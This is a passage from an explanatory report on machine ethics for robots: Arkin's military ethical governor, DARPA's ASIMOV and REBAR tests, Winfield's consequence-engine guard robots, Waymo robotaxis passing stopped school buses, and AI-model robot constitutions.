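Arkin defends the governor by comparing robots with human soldiers, who also make mistakes and sometimes commit crimes. Arkin accepts that people struggle to tell whether a target is legitimate in the confusion of battle, and expects that robots may eventually do better, partly because they can process information faster, use a wider range of sensors and receive data from many vantage points at once. Arkin also argues that a robot can hold fire when it is unsure, because it has no life to protect.

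Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) take the same view in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy. In their view, stress and anger would not lead a robot to overreact or take revenge for dead comrades, and it could report crimes it witnessed. Their goal is a machine that behaves better than humans do, rather than one that never errs. They call this a low standard, given how often soldiers break the law.

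In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), Sharkey objects that robots of the time lacked the sensing needed to separate civilians from combatants, or to recognise people who were wounded or surrendering. He adds that programmers have no usable definition of a civilian, because Protocol I defines a civilian as a person who is not a combatant. Even with perfect sensors, he argues, a robot would lack the common sense to understand what was going on around it.

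The first objection is somewhat weaker now than in 2012, at least for vehicles and equipment, because computer vision has improved so much. The lack of a definition is also less of an obstacle, since a program can learn from labelled examples. But a photograph of a man loading boxes into a truck does not show where the boxes are going, so the people who label the examples would need information that the robot's camera will not have.

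Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello argue in a 2012 chapter that robots moved from battlefields without civilians to places where civilians live have to judge what people intend and feel. A person running towards a checkpoint may be attacking it or fleeing to it. Humans often work this out by imagining themselves in the other person's position, and Guarini and Bello point out that a machine without emotions could not predict people's behaviour that way.

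A machine might still learn the outward signs of fear without feeling any. But the base-rate problem makes it hard to do this reliably enough, because attackers are rare among the people who run towards checkpoints. A more convincing reply is to limit where the robot works. Lin and colleagues suggest that it may need to act ethically only in the specific situations where an army deploys it. A robot that attacks incoming missiles over open sea, for example, hardly needs to understand anyone's intentions. However, this reply doesn't help in villages, where soldiers most need help telling combatants from civilians.

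The comparison with soldiers is fair in principle, but it requires error rates for humans and robots in the same situations, and neither Arkin's demonstrations nor these objections include any. Arkin's argument is strongest for crimes of anger or panic, which a veto could prevent. It is much weaker for honest misidentification, because a robot without anger or panic can still mistake civilians for combatants, which is the risk to the 49 civilians in the village example.

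Arkin's team also designed an "ethical adaptor" that lets a robot respond to its own mistakes. After an attack, the robot compares the actual damage with its estimate. If the damage was worse than estimated, a variable called "guilt" rises, and the robot loses its more destructive weapons first and eventually all of them. In the team's example, a bomb kills two noncombatants whom the robot did not expect to harm, and ground forces discover the deaths. Without their report, a robot that had mistaken the dead for fighters would not have raised its guilt value for those deaths.

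It is unclear whether any of this reached the armed forces. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers who hand in such a project "get little or no feedback".

### Policy in late 2026

The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, said that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not require a person to approve each target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The advocacy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (ARI, 2026) urges Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in lethal decisions.

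Meanwhile, the Pentagon is expanding its use of these systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

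States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the November 2026 review conference ended with a plan for a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

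Part of the ICRC's case for binding rules on autonomous weapons concerns situation assessment. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of such weapons probably will not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. A commander without this knowledge cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage for a particular attack, and has to rely on the machine to do so or on limits set in advance.

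### Measuring ethical difficulty

None of these policies sets an error rate that a weapon must meet. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is looking for ways to measure how well autonomous weapons follow ethical norms. Its programme, ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), is unrelated to a similarly named benchmark for robots run by AI models. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts to develop measures of how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready a system is to handle it. The programme does not build weapons. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

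The programme has two phases over 24 months, according to Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*. The New Republic reported that DARPA's 2024 budget request allotted the programme $5 million, with $22 million to follow in 2025.

Kitware, one of the ASIMOV contractors, helped to develop a DARPA-funded test that gives an idea of what such measurement can find. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) breaks five principles, such as "responsible" and "reliable", into 135 "observables" that a computer can check in a simulation. One observable might be whether a drone recognises a particular vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show it.

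Each observable has a difficulty score out of 100. In the vehicle example, the score depends on ratings for rain, fog, the drone's altitude and the time of day. The difficulty of a run is the lowest of these ratings, on the grounds that a success proves only that the system can handle that level of difficulty. A run in thick fog at noon counts as easy because the light is good. The ratings measure only how hard it is to see, so a run with a shepherd carrying a rifle on a clear day would also count as easy, even if it were hard to tell whether he was a combatant.

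Diller and colleagues tested a simulated quadrotor drone that searched for targets such as a mobile radar. They ran it in 215 configurations, varying the direction of approach, the targets' concealment, and how many civilians were nearby and how close they were. The drone classified civilians, enemies and other objects well, and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets that were close to civilians, even in the easy configurations. They conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

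The drone's perception does not seem to have caused this failure. The team's conditions for engaging a target are a confident detection, several views from different angles and a consistent label from frame to frame. None of them concerns bystanders, so the drone could recognise a civilian correctly and then ignore them. A governor with one more prohibition might prevent this, since the drone already has most of the evidence the rule would need.

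The drone's perception task was easier in the test than it would be in a war. In a simulation, the designers decide who is an enemy and what an enemy looks like. A mobile radar also cannot surrender, lose consciousness or return to civilian work, as a human fighter can.

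## Predicting harm before it happens: robots that guard a hazard

Arkin's governor can only block what a robot was about to do. A robot that has to keep somebody from walking into a hole must act before the person is harmed, so its situation assessment has to include a prediction of harm. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe such a robot in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. They tested it with other small robots standing in for people.

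### The consequence engine

The robot predicts with a *consequence engine*, a simulator that runs alongside its ordinary controller and works in a loop:

1. Record where the robot, the hazard and everyone else are now.
2. For each action open to the robot, simulate what would happen to everyone over the next 10 seconds.
3. Score the danger to each of them at the end.
4. Apply a rule to the scores and pass the preferred actions to the controller.

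Half a second later the loop starts again from fresh positions and keeps nothing from the previous round.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a robot and a person both heading for a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a fall.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
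| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

Under this rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the person. Here it goes right and bumps into the person, because a bump is less dangerous than a fall. This reasoning is consequentialist, since the robot scores harm it causes the same way as harm it allows. Winfield and colleagues point out that the rule resembles Asimov's First Law.

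Computing speed limited how much the robot could simulate. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, enough to follow 30 actions for 10 seconds each. The team therefore laid a grid of 30 points over part of the arena, and each action was a move to one of them.

### One robot in danger, then two

The guard was an e-puck, a small wheeled robot. The hazard was a "virtual hole", a 60-centimetre square of the arena floor marked out in software. A second e-puck acted as the proxy human. It could not detect the hole and drove straight at it, but it swerved to avoid obstacles.

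In every run with one proxy, the guard left its route, got in the proxy's way and made it swerve clear of the hole. The guard then continued to its own destination.

The team then added a second proxy, at the same distance from the hole as the first. The time available was enough to save at least one of them. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs:

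| Proxies saved | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 14 | 42% |
| one | 16 | 48% |
| both | 3 | 9% |

In the failed runs, the guard started towards one proxy, turned towards the other almost at once and reached neither in time. The successes depended on small chance variations in where and when the robots started, which sometimes led the engine to detect one danger before the other. The guard then reached that proxy first and occasionally had time to reach the second.

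As in the tests of SLEEC@run.time, the guard robot did not have to perceive much. Overhead cameras tracked all the robots, and the guard got the hole's location from the software. The simulator ran on a laptop, but the guard had to make its own predictions, unlike most of the systems in Dennis and Fisher's survey.

### Why the guard wavered

The engine predicted the proxies' movements crudely, by assuming that each would continue in a straight line at its current speed. This assumption was probably not to blame. It had worked every time with one proxy, because the engine corrected its errors twice a second.

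The rule did contribute, because it gave no reason to prefer one proxy to the other. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a tie-breaker because they thought ethicists should choose it rather than engineers. That is reasonable for deciding whom to save, but hardly any ethicist would object to saving either one, and saving neither is clearly worse. A commenter on Winfield's blog quoted a passage from Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn* in which robots faced with two equal harms choose at random and stick to their choice.

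The guard could not stick to its choice. Suppose that two people will reach a hole in 8 seconds and that a robot midway between them needs 6 seconds to reach either. If it heads for the first person for more than 1 second, which is only two rounds of the engine, and then switches to the second, it arrives too late.

The lack of commitment also made the guard's predictions about itself wrong. Each simulation assumed that the robot would carry out one action for the full 10 seconds, but the robot could abandon that action after half a second. For example, the prediction that going left would save the left-hand proxy was true only if the robot kept going left.

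So the tie let the robot waver, and the robot failed because it didn't commit to a choice. A fixed tie-breaker, such as "save the one on the left", would probably have prevented this, and so would a memory of the last choice. But starting afresh each time also let the robot tolerate bad predictions. A robot that never reconsidered would keep chasing someone who had already turned away from the hole.

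### Five options instead of thirty

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) rebuilt the system on Nao humanoids in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*. Their arena had two small tables, and they designated one as dangerous. The guard considered at most five actions instead of 30: walking to either table, or to one of three points on the other robot's predicted path. It discarded any point it could not reach before the other robot. Vanderelst and Winfield defend the short list partly because it keeps the robot responsive, and partly because one study of human reasoning found that people seem to weigh only two or three strategies at a time.

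The guard scored a proxy's safety from its predicted final distance d, in metres, from the dangerous table:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

The score is 0.5 at 25 centimetres and passes 0.75 at about 36 centimetres. The guard took its orders and its own safety into account only when the score was above 0.75. In four experiments, each with a single proxy, it avoided danger when nothing else was at stake, walked into danger when ordered to, and left its route to stop a proxy that was heading for the dangerous table. It also disobeyed an order until it had stopped the proxy, then carried out the order.

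The guard can choose well only if its short list includes a good option. All three interception points lie on the path that the guard predicts, so if it mistakes the person's destination, all three may be useless. The guard inferred the destination from the direction of the proxy's head, and Vanderelst and Winfield had programmed the proxy to look where it was going. A person might glance at one table while walking to the other. The list also contains only places to walk to, so the guard cannot shout a warning or move the hazard. Dennis and Fisher add that generating the list already involves ethical choices, since the robot can never choose an option that is missing.

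To reduce wavering, this version also required a new action to beat the next best by at least 0.2 before the guard adopted it. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) reports that when the team ran the same code with two proxies, the guard still changed target in three of five trials. Winfield calls the robot "pathologically indecisive" and attributes this partly to the engine, which still made a fresh choice about once a second.

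In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues changed how the robot's options are generated. Their ethical software first checks the actions that the ordinary controller suggests. If all of them leave the person too close to danger, it generates its own interception points. They also added a rule for when the person is still far from the hazard. Other things being equal, the robot should choose the point where it will wait longest before the person arrives. With this rule, the guard was standing in the proxy's path in time, whereas without it, errors in the predicted walking times made the guard reach the proxy from the side.

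### Proofs about the choice

A programmer can check the rule separately from the predictions, and the 2014 rule needs this check because it has a gap as written. If the person is standing safely to the robot's right and the hole is straight ahead, going right would cause a collision. The person is therefore not equally safe under every action, so the second branch applies. That branch accepts any action that leaves the person unharmed, including driving into the hole.

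Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) closed this gap in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. Their engine first keeps the actions that are best for humans, then, from those, chooses the ones best for the robot. They used a program to check the engine on every combination of four possible outcomes for four unnamed actions. This proved, for example, that the engine selects an action that lets a human fall only if every other action does too.

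The proof takes the predicted outcomes as given. When Dennis and colleagues put the engine into a simulated world of 25 squares with two humans, one of them still fell into the hole with a probability of about 72 per cent. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, the closest safe square to its goal. Nobody was in danger yet, so the engine allowed the move, but the hole now lay between the robot and the second human. The world was much cruder than the real arena, so the percentage is weak evidence about real robots, but the cause of the failure is more general. The engine evaluates one action at a time and cannot detect that a harmless move now will leave the robot with only bad options later.

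For the same reason, the 2014 guard could never plan to save one proxy and then the other. With 30 options for the first move and 30 for the second, it would have had 900 plans to test. Even if each test covered just 10 simulated seconds, its computer would have needed 15 seconds to run them all, and both proxies would have reached the hole by then.

Proofs also take much longer as the number of candidate actions grows. Bremner and colleagues verified their rules for two candidate actions in under a minute per property. With three, each proof took between 64 and 77 hours, even after they added assumptions to simplify the problem.

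### Harms that a simulator cannot show

Simulation is well suited to predicting collisions because a simulator can calculate whether two bodies will touch from their positions and movements, and the robot can observe a few seconds later whether the prediction was right.

A loss of privacy has no physical location, so a robot cannot predict it from where people and objects will move. Suppose a care robot is about to tell a visiting daughter that her father has missed his pills. A simulator can predict that the robot will speak and that she will hear, but it cannot work out from this whether her father minds, what she already knows or what he agreed to last month. Dennis and Fisher think that simulations of information flow might reveal privacy risks on social media, but probably not in a family or among health workers. Dennis and colleagues add that their engine gives an outcome the same score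 in every context, which is too simple for a home where privacy and the duty to report a problem conflict.

Respecting autonomy poses a similar problem. A person who has not noticed a hole and an engineer who has come to inspect it may walk towards it along the same path. The guard robot would block both, and it would count blocking the engineer as a rescue. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a robot in a smoker's home, which might check that the smoker knows the risks and, if so, should let them smoke.

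The robot usually has to ask a person to find out what they know. Winfield describes an extension in which the guard calls out "danger!" to another robot. If the other robot answers "ok, understood", the guard reclassifies it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and lets it go on. This is an improvement, although a confused patient might also say "ok" without understanding the danger.

### Newer robots that step in unasked

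People also change course in response to the robot. Winfield reports a test in which two robots, each with a consequence engine, walked towards each other. In one of five runs, each predicted that the other would go straight on, both turned the same way, and they had to shuffle around each other. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) points out that people also predict what the robot will do, and that a robot that ignores this will predict their behaviour badly.

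*Towards Shared Embodied Intelligence in Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid, ergoCub, whose model of its human partner is still purely reactive, and leaves forecasting the partner's movements to future work. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) uses a language model to simulate how a person at home responds to something their robot has done, such as moving a laptop to the sofa. The simulated person may put the laptop back, leave it there or drop the plan that involved it. No calculation of speed and direction could predict these reactions, but the language model's predictions need checking against real households.

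Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, tested whether AI models can judge when to act. For *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, they generated short videos of accidents from hospital injury reports and asked models for the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from those of human raters by 0.75 seconds on average, and were within half a second in 56 per cent of the videos. A person walking at a normal pace covers about a metre in 0.75 seconds, so an error of that size could determine whether a robot arrives in time. The test was also easier than guarding a real hazard in one respect, because the models judged a finished clip, whereas a robot has to decide before the accident happens.

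A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, made larger errors in a different test. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) reports 60 cases in which a system watches continuously and chooses when to speak or act. GPT-6 Astra mistimed its warnings by an average of 4.08 seconds and its task guidance by 12.56 seconds. The tests differ too much to show which model is better, but four seconds is half the time available in the example of the two people and the hole.

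Researchers seem to have paid less attention recently to commitment than to timing. The closest parallel is *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for robots that deal with people in places such as shopping malls. It tests whether a robot keeps talking when its listener murmurs "mm-hm" but stops for a real interruption. The 2014 guard lacked a similar ability to ignore small changes and respond to important ones.

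Under the same benchmark, a robot should alert a caregiver, without being asked, when it notices that someone may fall. If a person declines an unsolicited offer of help, the robot must stop approaching and not press the offer. This rule protects autonomy better than the guards did, and it does little harm when the robot was offering directions. It is much less clear that a robot should back off when the person refusing help is about to step into a hole they have not seen.

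## A clear rule on real roads: robotaxis and stopped school buses

The guard robots worked in small arenas under rules that their designers had chosen. Driverless taxis, or *robotaxis*, drive on public roads and have to follow rules that legislators wrote for human drivers. One of the simplest is to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly broken this rule in Atlanta and Austin, and they continued to do so after the company updated their software to prevent it.

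### What the law requires

Under the Texas statute, reproduced in Texas Public Law's *Passing a School Bus; Offense*, drivers approaching from either direction must stop before they reach a school bus that has stopped on the road to pick up or drop off a student, if the bus is operating its visual signal. They may not go on until the bus moves again, its driver signals them to proceed, or the visual signal is off. The signal is either red flashing lights or a stop sign, according to Texas DPS's *DPS Reminds Drivers of Traffic Dangers Associated with New School Year*. The sign is usually on a *stop arm* that swings out from the side of the bus.

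Drivers on a separate roadway need not stop. FindLaw's *Passing a School Bus; Offense* defines two roadways as separate only if they are divided by a physical barrier, a space closed to vehicles or a section built to impede traffic. A left-turn lane does not make them separate.

The law protects children who may be about to cross, but drivers do not have to predict whether a child will. Legislators chose a conspicuous stand-in, the signal on the bus, much as Townsend and colleagues used a person's instructions as a stand-in for autonomy. Even so, a robotaxi has to assess several conditions:

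| Condition | What can make it hard to assess |
|---|---|
| The vehicle is a school bus | other buses look similar |
| It has stopped for students | they may be on the far side of the bus |
| Its lights are flashing or its stop arm is out | the bus itself or another vehicle may hide them |
| It is on the same roadway | a turn lane and a barrier have different legal effects |
| The duty to wait has not ended | the signal may be out of view but still on |

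The last condition is easy to get wrong because a car that creeps forward can move to where its sensors no longer detect the lights. Its software then has to keep a record that they were flashing a moment earlier.

The conditions also vary by state. In Georgia, drivers must stay stopped until all the passengers have cleared the roadway and either the signals are off or the bus has moved, according to Georgia DDS's *Section 9 Continued*, part of the state's driver manual. A robotaxi in Atlanta therefore has to check for children even after the lights go out. In 2018, Georgia legislators exempted oncoming drivers from stopping on a road divided by a turn lane, as the Georgia Attorney General's Office (2018) noted, but they later reversed this, according to School Transportation News' *GA School Bus Passing Bill Amended*.

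### Atlanta, Austin and the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove along its left side, passing close to students who were getting off. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that earlier incidents were likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

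Austin's school district had better evidence than most because it had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses, as School Transportation News reported. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of those five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

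On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. No car had to go to a garage. Waymo had already installed the new software between 5 and 17 November, so some of the five violations after its letter may have involved cars still waiting for the update. Waymo listed 12 citations that it attributed to the fault, and no collisions.

### The fault that Waymo reported

The recalled cars could recognise a school bus well enough to slow down or stop for it. Then they moved off too soon. Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

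1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with its signals on.
2. Its software concluded that the car might be in the way of the bus, or of another vehicle with priority.
3. A feature that keeps Waymo's cars from blocking such vehicles made it drive on.

The feature already existed, but the trouble began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The new method led the software to classify cars stopped for a bus as blocking a priority vehicle.

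This was a rule conflict set off by a mistake in situation assessment. One rule required the car to wait and another required it to get out of the way, and the software gave the second rule priority. The mistaken prediction did harm only because the ranking was also wrong, and the ranking would have mattered much less if the prediction had been right. Waymo's update changed the ranking so that a car no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

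Texas law has no exception for a driver who thinks they are blocking the bus, although the bus driver can wave them on. Waymo's software had in effect added such an exception. This conflict between the law and the software resembles the one between the fall rule and the smoke-alarm rule in Calinescu and colleagues' care robot. A tool that compares rules in pairs could probably have found it if somebody had written both rules in a form the tool could process. The tool would not have shown how often the software would wrongly classify a car as blocking the bus.

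### A question sent to Michigan

A different failure occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026, two months after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, used video to reconstruct it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

The bus had stopped in a westbound lane with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way. Only a turn lane separates the two directions there, so Texas law required the car to stop, and it was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a *remote assistance* agent, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

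Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally, four of them before the agent answered. If their drivers were typical, Waymo could be better than human drivers at stopping for school buses without being very good at it.

ETHICAA had suggested that a machine might pass a decision to another agent when its principles conflicted. Here the car asked an agent a question of fact, received a wrong answer, and applied the rule correctly to that answer. The question combined two conditions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so a "No" did not show which condition the agent thought was unmet. Asking about each separately might have exposed the mistake.

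The formula for the patient monitor's alarm can show whether one "No" should be enough, with F as the harm of waiting needlessly and M as the harm of passing an active bus. Suppose M is 999 times F. The car should then wait unless the probability that the signals are on is below 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the car begins at 50 per cent, and that agents always answer correctly when the signals are off but wrongly say "No" to 1 in 100 active buses. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is

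0.5 × 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 1 per cent

That is ten times too high, so the car should keep waiting or ask somebody else. These numbers are invented, but they show that a fairly reliable human may not be reliable enough.

Human help may also run short if a power cut turns off many traffic lights and many cars request advice at once. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) includes a photograph of a Waymo car halted in the road during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, but the photograph cannot show whether the car was waiting for advice.

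In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo what criteria its cars and remote staff use to decide that a car may proceed despite a stopped bus. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about the industry's use of remote assistance.

### Which explanation fits which incident

Officials have documented a cause, or part of one, for only some of the incidents.

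| Incident | On record | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 22 September 2025 | the car stopped, then drove around the bus | whether it had seen the signals |
| Incidents covered by the recall, September to November 2025 | according to Waymo, a wrong prediction and a wrong ranking of rules | how many of Austin's 19 violations this explains |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | a remote agent wrongly answered "No" | why the car had to ask, and why the agent was wrong |
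| Austin, 14 January and 25 March 2026 | Waymo cars passed stopped buses | the cause |

Waymo said its car in Atlanta could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign, according to the December 2025 news report *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. This is plausible for a car approaching from the side, but the car then crossed in front of the bus and drove past the stop arm. The earliest event in the recall report happened on the same day, but it may be a separate incident. Waymo does not give its location and describes a car that slowed to 5 miles an hour, whereas NHTSA describes the Atlanta car as having stopped.

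Misread signals may explain some of the Austin cases. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said that the company was working with the district to collect data on different lighting patterns (The Verge, 2026). This suggests that Waymo was not sure its cars recognised every bus signal. But no official document identifies an incident in which a car detected the signals and misread them, or wrongly determined that they had been turned off. The fault that led to the recall was different, because those cars moved for another reason while they were still required to wait.

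The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the 12 January incident or the 25 March incident. It added the March incident to the same investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Soon after the investigation began in January 2026, Philip Koopman, who researches self-driving car safety, wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

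### Most incidents came after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* (RQ26006) covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether Waymo's fix was adequate and why incidents had continued. NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). A recall query can lead to a further recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

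The website Bot Mutiny (2026) read the filing for *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* and found that NHTSA had kept the total number of incidents confidential. Without the total or the dates, it is hard to interpret the claim that "most" came after the fix. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update, and almost a year passed between the update and the query. The cars could therefore have passed stopped buses much less often after the fix and still have done so more times in total.

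The Austin figures suggest some improvement, though not much at first. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. That was five more in about eight weeks, or 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 before. But if three of those weeks were school holidays, the rate was one per school week, and numbers this small could easily fall by a third by chance.

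Waymo told reporters in November 2026 that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March". In Austin, where every bus has cameras, that is fairly good evidence of progress, even allowing for the summer holidays. Elsewhere it may be weaker evidence, because a car can pass a stopped bus without getting a ticket. The first event in Waymo's recall report, for example, did not lead to a citation.

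NHTSA also defines an incident broadly. In its questions to Waymo, it included passing a bus that was only beginning to extend its stop arm or was finishing its stop. Such cases may explain part of the gap between its count and Waymo's.

### A failure of assessment or an ordinary fault

The school bus violations are a strong example for anyone who shares ETHICAA's doubts about situation assessment. The rule takes two sentences to state, and the signal is designed to catch a driver's eye. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, yet they broke the rule week after week, and again after a repair. Wendy Ju, who studies human-robot interaction at Cornell Tech, told The Verge that designers find it hard to know what to design for unless they have some idea of everything that might happen.

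Waymo's defenders can answer that this was a software fault like many others. An update introduced it, engineers found it in October, and the company sent out a fix within weeks. TechCrunch's *Waymo probed by National Transportation Safety Board over illegal school bus behavior* quotes Peña as saying that the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". Even if that means only 2,000 encounters, Austin's 1.5 violations a week are few by comparison, although violations in other cities would have to be added.

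Waymo's overall crash record also looks good. Waymo says its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, a figure quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. The 92 per cent reduction in BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* is probably the same figure, since that is roughly what 12 times fewer works out to. In December 2025, Waymo reported a fivefold reduction in injury crashes of all kinds.

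These figures count injuries, but most illegal passes injure nobody, whether a human or a robotaxi is driving. The absence of collisions in Austin is also limited evidence of safety. If each illegal pass had a 10 per cent chance of hitting a child, 24 passes would still end without a collision about 8 per cent of the time (0.9²⁴). The real risk is surely far lower, partly because, as Waymo points out, the cars can still detect pedestrians while passing a bus. But detection does not prevent every collision. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour near a school in Santa Monica, California, braked for a child but still hit her, according to the NTSB. She had minor injuries.

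Waymo has also said that, after the November update, its cars became better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. It may be right, but checking this would require knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers pass active buses, per encounter and in the same places. Arkin's comparison of robots with soldiers also lacked such figures.

The ordinary-fault explanation fits the incidents that the recall covers, but it cannot explain all the others. If the wrong ranking had been the only problem, incidents should have almost stopped on 17 November 2025. Some incidents may also predate the fault. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), and any before the August software release must have had another cause.

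ETHICAA's point about assessment therefore still holds, but more narrowly. The documented causes of Waymo's failures were a wrong prediction about what another vehicle was about to do and an uncertainty that a human resolved incorrectly, not difficulty seeing buses. A machine whose only rule was to stop for school buses would never have had to predict whether it was in the way. The bus rule is simple, but the car follows many other rules at once and has to assess their conditions too.

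Later, in May 2026, Waymo also recalled cars that might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In June it recalled cars over their behaviour in freeway construction zones. Its filing with NHTSA (2026) shows that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, and began lifting the restrictions only after it had started installing new software.

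Austin's school district had asked for a similar precaution, a pause during the hours when its buses were on the road. The pause would have prevented almost every situation in which the cars had to judge a school bus's signals. It would also have taken them off Austin's streets for more than eight hours each school day, and Waymo was sure at the time that its fix had worked.

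## Rules written in plain language: constitutions for robots run by AI models

Waymo's engineers had to turn a short traffic rule into software, and the cars failed when another rule also applied. A *vision-language model*, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, may spare designers much of this work. They can write a rule in ordinary English, put it at the start of the model's instructions, and ask the model whether a proposed action would break it. Researchers call a set of such rules a *constitution*.

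In 2009, roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues recall this answer and argue that AI models have removed the obstacle.

### Conditions that nobody has to list

If they are right, there is strong reason to doubt ETHICAA's claim about general rules. In the systems described so far, designers had to name every condition, and the robot could fail if they forgot one. The designers of the fall rule had to think of an unresponsive person, Assadi and Inverardi had to give a value to socks, and Arkin's governor needed an explicit statement that a hospital was nearby.

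A vision-language model has learned from many pictures and texts what injured people, undressed people and hospitals look like, and what people usually want done about them. It can apply "help anyone who may be hurt" to a man who groans, a woman who does not answer and a toddler with a marble in his mouth, even if the designer didn't anticipate any of these cases. It can also start from a photograph, so it doesn't need an "oracle" to supply the facts.

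The model can also take context into account. In one of Sermanet and colleagues' scenes, a chainsaw lies on a table. Picking it up to cut off a table leg may be right for a robot that is demolishing wooden structures, but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. A fixed rule about chainsaws would get one of these cases wrong. The model can get both right because it combines the picture with a sentence about the robot's job. ETHICAA was correct that no machine can identify the whole context of a situation, but people can't either, and a robot may need only as much context as a sensible person would use.

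On this view, "do no harm" could be an operational principle just as it stands.

### Building the ASIMOV benchmark

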